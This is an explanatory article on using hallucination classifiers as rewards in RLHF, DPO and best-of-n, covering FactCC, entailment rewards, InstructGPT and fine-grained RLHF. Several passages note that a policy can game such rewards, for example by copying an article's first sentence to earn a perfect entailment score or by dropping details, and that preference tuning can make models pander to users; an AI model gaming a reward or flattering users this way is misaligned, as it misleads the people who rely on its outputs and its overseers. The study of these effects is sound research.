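# Reducing hallucination in language models with trained classifiers and preference tuning

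## How a hallucination classifier becomes a training reward

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. It writes by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. The resulting text is fluent whether or not it is accurate or supported by a source. A hallucination is content that is false or that the model's source does not support. The source might be a news article to summarise, a page of search results or a photograph to describe. When there is no source, the output can only be checked against facts about the world.

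One way to reduce hallucination starts with people labelling the hallucinated outputs in a sample from the model. A second model, the hallucination classifier, learns to predict their labels, and developers then tune the original model towards outputs that the classifier scores as free of hallucination. The classifier can score far more outputs than annotators could read. The model being tuned is called the policy, and the classifier in this role is called a reward model. The procedure is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers also use to make chatbots helpful and polite.

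In one small example task, a user asks a controversial question, a retrieval system fetches arguments for and against from a curated collection, and the model must rewrite those arguments as readable prose without adding anything. Two overlapping groups, mostly at Google, worked on this task. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) built classifiers for it in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, and Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tuned a model against such a classifier in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*.

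### Unsupported content and factual error

In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, one list contained two arguments about student debt. The first was that it is unfair to deny student debtors the bankruptcy protection other debtors have, and the second was that discharging the debt would only be a temporary bandage on inflated college costs. A version of the model close to its untuned state reproduced both, then added that student debt weighs disproportionately on low-income borrowers. The added claim may well be true, but it is a hallucination because the list did not contain it.

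Conversely, if an argument on the list is false and the model repeats it faithfully, the output contains a factual error but no unsupported content. So a model can fail either test while passing the other. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) use "faithfulness" only for agreement with the source and "factuality" only for agreement with the world. They note that some researchers treat the source as the fact, which merges the two. Their standard definition of hallucination is generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source.

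Within that definition, Ji and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which can't be confirmed or refuted from it. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that says 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one if those trials don't appear in the source. Extrinsic content is sometimes correct and even useful, as the detail about low-income borrowers might be to a reader who wants background. Whether to penalise it depends on the task, and whoever writes the labelling instructions decides this before training starts.

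The decision also determines what information the classifier needs. It needs only the list and the answer to detect unsupported content, but detecting factual errors requires knowledge of the world, either from its own training or from a search.

For the rewriting task, Chang and colleagues defined a hallucination narrowly, as a response containing at least one argument that was not in the provided list. They counted the complete omission of a listed argument as a coverage error and classed smaller distortions, such as changing "consensus" to "unanimity", as ambiguous errors.

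Labels also differ in how much detail they give. Liu and colleagues used one label per answer, 1 if it was free of hallucination and 0 if not. This takes little work, but a long paragraph with one invented clause gets the same 0 as a paragraph that is entirely invented, and the label doesn't show where the error is. Annotators can instead label each sentence, or mark the exact span of words that lacks support, as Chang and colleagues also had them do. These finer labels take more work per answer but locate errors more precisely.

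### From labels to a score

A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, but a reward has to be a single number. There are two common ways to get that number from a language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual one for reward models, which adds a new linear layer on top of the last layer of a copy of the language model, so that the network outputs one number instead of a distribution over the vocabulary. With yes/no labels, a logistic function then maps that number to the range from 0 to 1, and training moves the result towards each example's label.

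The other way leaves the output layer alone. Chang and colleagues gave a 62-billion-parameter model the user's question, the list of arguments and the response, and tuned it to answer "NO" if the response contained a full error and "YES" otherwise. At scoring time they ignored every other token and compared these two:

score for "clean" = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives "YES" a probability of 0.6 and "NO" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The hallucination score is one minus this score, or 0.25.

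Researchers usually report the quality of a hallucination classifier as its ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the classifier rates a random hallucinated response as more suspect than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The classifier of Chang and colleagues reached 0.953 on hallucinations that the generator had produced by itself, even though the training set contained only artificial ones. The researchers had made these by deleting an argument from the list and leaving the response unchanged, so that the response contained an argument that was no longer on the list.

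The figure depends heavily on the test set. The same classifier scored 0.998 on artificial errors in responses close to the wording of the list, and 0.851 on the ambiguous errors. Liu and colleagues report 0.986 for their reward model, but they tested it on different examples, so we can't tell from these scores which classifier is better. Scores also depend on whether the task is to identify responses that contain a hallucination or the hallucinated words themselves. A simple measure of word overlap between list and response scored 0.840 on the first task and only 0.673 on the second.

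ROC AUC also doesn't give the error rate at the one threshold a user will choose, because it averages over all thresholds. Nor does it show what share of flags are correct, which depends on how common hallucinations are. At a threshold that catches 90% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, 69% of flags are correct if one answer in five is hallucinated. If tuning lowers that rate to one in fifty, only 16% of flags are correct, even though the ROC AUC is unchanged.

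### The objective and its solution

Suppose developers tuned the policy only to maximize its score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimal policy would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or spread it in some way over several that tie. This would happen even with a flawless reward. In the rewriting task, a policy that always copied the arguments verbatim would add nothing and score perfectly, and the objective would not favor more readable prose.

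RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage of tuning. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer, π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[ r(x, y) ] is the average reward of the policy's answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

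This objective has an exact solution:

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(q/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals q. Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

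In the rewriting task, for example, a perfect classifier gives every clean answer a reward of 1 and every hallucinated answer a reward of 0. The weight of each clean answer is then multiplied by exp(1/β), while each hallucinated answer keeps its weight, since exp(0) is 1. If the reference model hallucinates in 20% of its answers, the odds of a clean answer start at 4 to 1. (The 20% is an assumption, but a plausible one, since Chang and colleagues found errors, including coverage errors, in 20.0% of responses when they sampled with a fair amount of randomness.) At β = 1, the odds become 4 × 2.718, or 10.9 to 1, and the hallucination rate falls to 8.4%. At β = 0.5, they become 29.6 to 1, and the rate falls to 3.3%.

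| β | Odds of a clean answer multiplied by | Hallucination rate at the optimum | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| no tuning | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 13.2% | 0.016 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 8.4% | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 3.3% | 0.124 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | about 0.001% | 0.223 |

Even a perfect classifier leaves some hallucination because of the divergence penalty. Removing every hallucinated answer would add 0.2 to the average reward but produce a divergence of log(1/0.8), or 0.223. At β = 1, the penalty would exceed the gain, so the policy would score lower than if it had not changed. Clean answers all become more likely by the same factor, so their relative frequencies stay the same. A phrasing that was twice as common as another among the clean answers remains twice as common, which is how the penalty protects the original model's style.

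The arithmetic also assumes that every prompt starts with a 20% hallucination rate. If a third of the prompts instead produce hallucinations 60% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 20%, but the optimum at β = 1 only lowers it to 11.9%. This is because the solution applies to each prompt separately, and the prompts that produce hallucinations start from worse odds.

All of this describes an optimum that training only approximates. As Liu and colleagues note, nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. In practice, a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the policy, scores them, and adjusts its weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1, for which the table gives about one hallucination in 88,000 answers, a rate nobody should expect from a real model. Korbak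 and colleagues distinguish two causes of such shortfalls. The classifier can err, which makes the target wrong, or training can fail to reach the target. A smaller β makes the policy follow the classifier more closely, including its mistakes.

Another limit of ROC AUC is that it depends only on the order of the scores, while the solution depends on the differences between them. A classifier that gives every clean answer 0.51 and every hallucinated answer 0.50 has a perfect ROC AUC of 1. As a reward at β = 1, it multiplies the odds of a clean answer by only exp(0.01), which lowers a hallucination rate of 20% to 19.8%.

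### Pairwise preferences and DPO

In most RLHF the annotators do not pass verdicts on single answers. They see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. To turn choices into a reward, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

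σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 a 73% chance, a gap of 3 a 95% chance. Training the reward model means minimising −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) over the collected pairs, where r⁺ is the reward of the answer people chose and r⁻ that of the answer they rejected.

A pairwise reward has no fixed zero. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted preference. Rafailov and colleagues show that it doesn't change the optimal policy either, so it is harmless for tuning. But without a fixed zero, nobody can set a threshold on the reward and treat every answer below it as hallucinated. If both answers in a pair invent an argument, the annotator must still prefer one. If neither answer contains a hallucination, the annotator must still choose, probably on style, and the reward model then learns style. A yes/no label avoids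 this because two clean answers both get a 1, but it doesn't record which one reads better.

The two kinds of reward also differ in scale. A yes/no score cannot exceed 1, so it can multiply the odds of a clean answer by at most exp(1/β). A pairwise reward has no upper bound, so a β that allows only small changes to the model with one kind of reward may allow drastic changes with the other.

Matching a clean answer with a hallucinated answer to the same prompt turns yes/no labels into preference pairs. At a 20% hallucination rate, two random answers form such a pair 32% of the time. At 3.3%, they do so about 6% of the time, so such pairs become rarer as the model improves.

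Pairs matter because they allow a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the exact solution above. Each reward function has an optimal policy, so one can run the formula backwards and express the reward through the policy: r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z(x). In the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two rewards counts, and both answers share the same prompt, so the intractable Z(x) drops out. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the reference model and no separate reward model:

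loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

averaged over all pairs, with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Each training step makes y⁺ more likely and y⁻ less likely, and it does so more strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero, and every pair carries the same weight.

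DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because it doesn't generate and score new text during training. This is also a weakness for reducing hallucination, because the policy learns from a fixed set of mistakes, usually made by the reference model, and gets no feedback on new mistakes it develops during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. To use DPO against hallucination, a classifier can decide which answer in each pair counts as better.

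### Best-of-n

A reward model can also improve answers without changes to the policy. The system draws n answers from the reference model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used this best-of-n procedure as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. With the perfect 0/1 classifier, best-of-n fails only if all n answers are hallucinated, so a 20% rate becomes 4% with two answers, 0.8% with three and 0.16% with four. The extra computation occurs when the model is used, because the system has to write n answers every time it needs one.

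Researchers often compare methods by the reward they gain at a given KL divergence, and for best-of-n many papers computed that divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound. In the rewriting example with n = 4, it gives 0.64, while the true divergence is 0.21 if ties between clean answers are broken at random. The bound keeps growing with n, but the true divergence in this example can never exceed 0.223, the value for removing hallucinations altogether. The formula is close to exact for moderate n when a real classifier scores long answers, because the scores rarely tie and the answers rarely repeat.

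### LoRA

Tuning a large model in the ordinary way means updating billions of weights and holding several numbers in memory for each. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction beside them. A weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns becomes

W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r (no relation to the reward) is a small number that the developer picks. Only A and B change in training. B starts at zero, so the tuned model starts out identical to the original, and subtracting BA at any time gives the original back. That suits RLHF, where the reference model has to stay available for the KL penalty.

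A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an example size from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, tested whether so small a correction can hold what a model learns from reinforcement learning, and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Its explanation is that each sampled answer yields a single reward, which carries roughly one bit of information. One of its runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million trainable parameters. A hallucination classifier that scores whole answers also returns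 one number per answer, so the same reasoning should apply. However, the experiments rewarded correct answers to math problems, where the reward is rarely wrong. Liu and colleagues used LoRA for both the reward model and the policy in the rewriting task, and their reward model had to learn from human labels what counts as an added argument. The reasoning about capacity does not cover that step, because an adapter can have enough parameters to learn the distinction but too few examples to learn it from.

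## The first rewards against hallucination, 2019 to 2023

Much of the early work on hallucination classifiers dealt with news summarisation, where a reader can check the summary against a single source article. Summarisation already had an automatic score, ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. Unsupported content did not reliably lower that score, so developers needed to train a classifier to provide the reward.

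### Why word overlap could not serve as the reward

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators check summaries of 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset. One article was about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A summarisation system turned this into the election of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as mayor. The party, the first name and the result were all wrong, but the summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, far above that system's average of 30.0.

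The references were unreliable too. Each XSum reference is the opening sentence of an article, and the source is the rest of the article. Journalists often put facts in the opening that they don't repeat later, and the annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of the references. The reference for the Goldsmith article includes the year 2016, which isn't in the source, so a summariser that adds the year gains ROUGE points for unsupported content. Ji and colleagues call such mismatches the main cause of hallucination that comes from training data, because a model trained on these pairs learns to write things its source doesn't contain.

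Across all the summaries, the rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and the annotators' judgements of faithfulness was only 0.197. *FEQA* (2020) also found that a summary can have a high ROUGE score without being faithful. *AgreeSum* (2021) made the same point but still used ROUGE as a coarse check, since a very low score can indicate that a summary is off-topic or far too short.

### FactCC

A classifier that compares a summary with its article needs examples of unsupported sentences to learn from, though it doesn't need a reference summary. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tried to crowdsource labels but found them too inconsistent to use. They instead generated unsupported sentences automatically and used them to train a classifier called FactCC.

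They started by drawing single sentences from news articles. A sentence taken straight from an article is consistent with it, and so is a paraphrase, which they produced by machine-translating the sentence into another language and back. To make inconsistent examples, they edited these sentences in one of four ways:

- They replaced a name with another name from the same article.
- They did the same with a number or a date.
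- They swapped a pronoun for another of the same grammatical type, such as "his" for "your".
- They added or removed a "not".

They also duplicated or deleted random words, because real summarisers make such slips and the classifier should not label them as factual errors. This gave 1,003,355 training examples, about half of them inconsistent, at almost no cost. The classifier was BERT, a small pretrained language model, which they tuned to label a sentence as consistent or inconsistent with an article.

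The researchers tested FactCC on 503 sentences written by real summarisation systems, which they had labelled themselves. It reached 74.15% accuracy with both classes weighted equally, where guessing would give 50%. The same BERT model reached only 51.51% after training on a general collection of sentence pairs with human labels, and 52.07% after training on a fact-checking collection. Training on artificial errors relevant to the task, in the right sort of text, worked better than training on human labels from elsewhere.

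FactCC would have been a weak reward, though. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.51, so at least one of the two was 0.51 or lower. In another test, each item paired an article sentence with one correct and one incorrect claim. FactCC scored the incorrect claim higher 30.0% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the best earlier classifier. Training a policy on such scores would often push it towards the worse of two sentences.

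Most of the errors FactCC missed were violations of common sense, which are easy for a person to spot but hard to produce with an editing rule. One summary in the paper, for example, described a woman in police custody as the quadriplegic man she was accused of abandoning. FactCC also checked one sentence at a time, so it could not detect a contradiction between two sentences of a summary. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) notes how hard it is to simulate every type of error, and *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) adds that FactCC fails on summaries that depart far from the article's wording. Its training sentences were copies, paraphrases or light edits of single sentences, so it had seen nothing like them. (Artificial errors can work better on a narrower task, as with the classifier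 for lists of arguments described earlier.)

FactCC was first used to check summaries. A version that also highlighted the suspect words helped annotators finish checking 21% faster. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020) retrained FactCC to evaluate a new summariser.

### Entailment as a score

A text entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the text is. Researchers had already labelled many sentence pairs for entailment, so others could train a classifier on them without editing sentences or labelling summaries. Maynez and colleagues tuned a larger BERT model on such pairs, and its scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at 0.431, more than twice the correlation for ROUGE-1.

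They then used the classifier to choose among summaries from four different systems, a form of best-of-n in which each candidate comes from a different model. This was an early version of the full remedy, except that they did not tune the summariser. The best single system wrote faithful summaries 26.9% of the time, and the selected summaries were faithful 31.5% of the time. Tuning the classifier further on their annotators' labels raised this only to 31.7%, although the chosen summaries lost less ROUGE. They expected a larger set of labels to help more.

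Studies disagreed on whether entailment or question answering better matched human judgements. *FEQA* generated questions from the summary and checked whether the article gave the same answers. It found that question answering had the highest correlation with human judgements, while entailment usually had no significant correlation. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment correlated better, and their own question-answering score had a correlation of 0.044. They suspected that errors compound when one model writes questions about a hallucinated summary and another answers them. Because results depended so much on the particular models and data, a score that worked in one study might not make a good reward in another.

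Maynez and colleagues also warned that entailment scores are easy to game, because an article always entails its own first sentence, so a summariser could score perfectly by copying it. This matters little when the classifier only evaluates finished summaries, but much more when a policy is trained to maximise the classifier's score.

Pasunuru and Bansal had already trained a summariser with an entailment reward in 2018, but they compared the summary with the reference summary instead of the article and didn't test whether faithfulness improved. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) trained a summariser with rewards from a classifier of named entities. Each summary's score was the lowest confidence among its entities, so a single suspect entity was enough to make the score low.

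### Entailment as the reward

The fullest test came from Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They began with T5, a language model from Google, in a version with 11 billion parameters, and tuned it on XSum in the ordinary supervised way. This supervised summariser became both the starting policy and the reference model. The reward came from an entailment classifier of the same size, which output "1" if the article entailed the summary and "0" if not. With P for the probability of "1", each summary y of an article x earned

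(1 − α) · log P + α · log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) )

The first part arrives once, at the end of the summary, and the second is the KL penalty, which accrues token by token. A larger α keeps the policy closer to the supervised model. Dividing by 1 − α gives the objective from the previous section, with log P as the reward and β = α/(1 − α). The exact solution then simplifies, because exp(log P / β) is just P raised to the power 1/β:

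q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · P^((1−α)/α) / Z(x)

Roit and colleagues tried α = 0.1, which makes the exponent 9, and α = 0.2, which makes it 4. At the optimum, a summary with P = 0.5 keeps 1/512 of its weight relative to one with P = 1 when α = 0.1, and 1/16 when α = 0.2. But a hallucinated summary that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.99 keeps 91% of its weight even at α = 0.1, so the reward does little to suppress errors the classifier misses.

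For each system, three raters judged each of 100 summaries by answering several yes-or-no questions. If a summary deviated even slightly from the article, they had to answer no to the question of whether the article supported it.

| Summaries | Classifier finds entailment | Raters find full support | Raters find the main points covered | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
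| Supervised, on filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |
| XSum references | not reported | 23.6% | 62.6% | not reported |

The share of supported summaries rose from 27.3% to 56.6%, with a margin of error of about 5 points on each figure. For the filtered model, Roit and colleagues used the same classifier to remove every training summary that failed the entailment test, about 40% of them, and repeated the supervised training. That gained only 4 points, within the margin of error, so most of the improvement came from training the policy on the scores of its own summaries. The raters judged 23.6% of the reference summaries to be supported, close to the 23.1% that Maynez and colleagues had found with different annotators, which suggests that both groups were measuring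 much the same thing.

The classifier accepted nearly 95% of the summaries from the α = 0.1 model, while the raters accepted 57%. The gap was almost as wide before tuning (37 points, compared with 38 afterwards), so the scores did not rise simply because the policy learned to fool the classifier. But the classifier missed most of the errors that remained. Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that a majority of raters had rejected, and 28 contained a small addition such as a name, number, place or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article did not mention his job. The classifier had accepted most of these, perhaps because it relied on facts from its own training instead of the article.

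### Shorter summaries with fewer details

The policy did not start copying from the article. The word-for-word overlaps between its summaries and the article stayed about one word long on average. Its summaries became 18% shorter at α = 0.1, and Roit and colleagues observed that the policy learned to avoid errors by mentioning fewer details.

They followed the α = 0.2 model's summaries of the same articles through training and picked 60 cases where the classifier's label changed, usually from not entailed to entailed. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail. One summary first said that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy's death at a water park, and a later version left out the suspicion of manslaughter. In 13 cases, the policy replaced a precise phrase with a vaguer one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about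 astronauts. In 16, it changed the main claim.

Leaving out details is a loss only if they were true. The raters found that the shorter summaries covered the main points 78.0% of the time, against 61.6% for the longer ones, and were more concise. An unsupported detail takes up space and adds nothing about the article, so dropping it can improve a one-sentence summary. In a longer report or a doctor's notes, a model that leaves out details could omit something the reader needs.

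With the same settings as the α = 0.2 model, a T5 with 220 million parameters cut its summaries to about half the length of the references, while versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed length only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger reference model gives lower probability to uninformative summaries, which raises the KL penalty for writing them.

They also compared their method with the model that OpenAI had tuned on human preferences between summaries in 2020. The classifier judged that the original Reddit posts entailed 94.1% of summaries from a supervised model, 94.6% from OpenAI's model and 99.4% from the model trained with the entailment reward. That last model had an advantage because the same classifier had supplied its reward, but a separate question-answering score also ranked it first. OpenAI's model had 6 billion parameters and wrote much longer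 summaries, averaging 37 tokens against the supervised model's 28, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Still, tuning on human preferences had not clearly made summaries better supported by the posts than ordinary supervised training had.

### What general preference training did to hallucination

By then OpenAI had applied preference training to a much wider range of tasks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters. They first produced a supervised model by tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations that contractors had written. They then had the contractors rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt, trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings, and used PPO to tune the supervised model to score higher on it. During PPO, the published models,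 called InstructGPT, were also trained on some of GPT-3's original text to preserve skills that PPO had otherwise weakened.

On tasks where the output should only use information from the prompt, such as summarisation, InstructGPT invented content in 21% of outputs and GPT-3 in 41%. OpenAI emphasised this comparison, but it combines the effects of two training stages, because InstructGPT was trained on demonstrations and then on preferences, and GPT-3 on neither. A chart in the same paper shows that the model trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than InstructGPT. Preference training therefore reversed some of the reduction that the demonstrations had achieved.

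Contractors nevertheless preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest supervised model about 73% of the time. One explanation is that they were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness when ranking outputs for training, and to put truthfulness first only in the final evaluations. The evaluations had a yes/no label for hallucination, but the reward model learned from the rankings alone. Answer length may also help explain why the supervised model hallucinated less. When discussing toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this model sometimes wrote very short or degenerate answers, and a very short answer has little room for invention.

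For factual errors the result was different. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, as trained automatic raters assigned them:

| Model | True, plain prompt | True and informative, plain prompt | True, told to decline if unsure | True and informative, told to decline if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
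| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| PPO alone | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

With a plain prompt, the preference stage made answers more truthful and much more informative. Nearly half of the supervised model's true answers were uninformative, such as "I have no comment". When the prompt told the models to give that reply unless they were certain, the supervised model became more truthful than InstructGPT, though mostly by declining to answer. So preference training increased unsupported content relative to the supervised model but reduced factual errors on at least some questions, and a single "hallucination" score would not show both effects.

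### Why hallucination needed its own labels

A ranking combines everything the annotator cares about. An answer that invents a detail may still win if it is fuller and better written than its rival, and the reward model then learns to score that combination highly. Tuning can then magnify a slight preference. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, so at the optimum, leaving aside the extra training on GPT-3's text, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival's by exp(5), or about 148. This can happen even if the reward model penalises invention, as long as the penalty is smaller than the reward for the qualities that come with it.

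Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT attributed theories to "some experts", then said there was no scientific evidence for them. It also hedged at length about what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues explained this hedging partly by their having told contractors to reward humility.

Later work raised the same concern. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) connects RLHF to models that pander to users' opinions, and *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) lists preference tuning among the stages that may put fluency ahead of factuality. However, the order of the stages does not by itself make hallucination worse. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), reasoning models trained with both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning tended to be more factual than their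 non-reasoning counterparts, while those trained with only one of the two tended to be less factual.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes data that OpenAI collected specifically to reduce hallucination. For open questions with no supplied source, OpenAI took ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual and gathered further labelled comparisons to train its reward models. For tasks with a supplied source, it had GPT-4 produce the comparisons. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version. If the check found no hallucinations, the original and the rewrite became a comparison pair, with the rewrite as the better answer. Otherwise, the process repeated, up to five times.

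Such a pair is much more specific than an ordinary ranking, because the two answers should differ mainly in the hallucinated content. But for supplied-source tasks, the labels came from GPT-4, the same model that made the errors. If GPT-4 missed a fabricated claim, the claim could remain in the "clean" answer, and the reward model would learn not to penalize it.

OpenAI withheld the details of how it built its datasets and trained GPT-4, citing competition and safety. It did not publish the number of comparison pairs, how often people agreed with GPT-4 that a rewrite contained no hallucinations, or a version of the model trained without these pairs, so outsiders could not tell how much the pairs had reduced hallucination.

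## Rewards trained on marked sentences and spans, from 2023

The summaries that Roit and colleagues rewarded were about one sentence long, so a low score left little doubt about where the error was. A chatbot's answer can run to several paragraphs, and when a classifier rejects the whole answer, the policy gets no information about which sentence was wrong. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Starting in 2023, several groups had annotators mark the wrong sentences or words and trained their models on the marks.

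### How much blame each sentence gets

Suppose a model uses a supplied passage to answer a question in five sentences, and only the third contains an invented date. If each sentence it writes independently has a 90% chance of being supported by the passage, about 59% (0.9⁵) of its five-sentence answers will be fully supported.

A whole-answer reward is 1 for an answer with no unsupported sentences and 0 for any other. Reinforcement learning compares each reward with the average, here 0.59, and makes the answer's tokens more or less likely in proportion to the difference. A sentence-level reward of +1 for a supported sentence and −1 for an unsupported one averages 0.8 per sentence.

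| Sentence | Supported? | Push from the whole-answer reward | Push from the sentence-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | −0.59 | +0.2 |
| 2 | yes | −0.59 | +0.2 |
| 3 | no | −0.59 | −1.8 |
| 4 | yes | −0.59 | +0.2 |
| 5 | yes | −0.59 | +0.2 |

The whole-answer reward works on average. In a five-sentence answer, the other four sentences are all supported 66% of the time, so a supported sentence gets an average push of 0.66 − 0.59, or +0.07. But each push is either +0.41 or −0.59, so it takes about 200 answers containing that sentence before the average is two standard errors above zero. For twenty-sentence answers, it takes about 2,600.

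The table simplifies PPO, which also credits a sentence with some of the reward that comes after it and trains a value model to predict the remaining reward at any point in the text. A very good value model would lower its prediction right after the invented date, which would penalize the third sentence even with a whole-answer reward. But the value model would have to learn to recognize invented dates from whole-answer rewards alone.

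### Fine-Grained RLHF

In place of one reward model for overall quality, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used three. Their policy was a version of T5 that answered ambiguous questions from supplied passages. They first tuned it on 1,000 answers written by people. It then answered about 2,800 more questions, and workers marked the errors in those answers. The workers often disagreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one, so the reward models learned to judge whole segments:

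- The relevance model checks each sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons) for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. It pays +1 or −1 on the sub-sentence's last token, with a weight of 0.3.
- The factuality model also reads the passages. It pays +1 or −1 on the last token of each sentence, depending on whether the passages support the sentence, with a weight of 0.5.
- The completeness model scores the whole answer and pays on its final token, with a weight of 0.3. It learned from pairs of answers in which one left out more information than the other.

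The KL penalty applies at every token as usual. In one example from the paper, an answer wrongly states that water takes longer to boil at high altitude, then correctly states that it boils at a lower temperature there. The factuality model gives a reward of −0.5 at the end of the first sentence and +0.5 at the end of the second. A conventional reward model gives the whole answer a single reward of −0.35.

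Wu and colleagues compared this policy with one tuned on ordinary preferences between whole answers, collected from the same workers. Workers then marked errors in the systems' answers to 200 test questions. The policy with three rewards made fewer factual errors than both the preference-tuned policy and a T5 model tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions. When workers compared the overall quality of the two policies' answers, they preferred the policy with three rewards in 30.5% of cases and the preference-tuned policy in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. Marking errors and comparing answers each took about 6 minutes per question, while writing an answer took 15 minutes.

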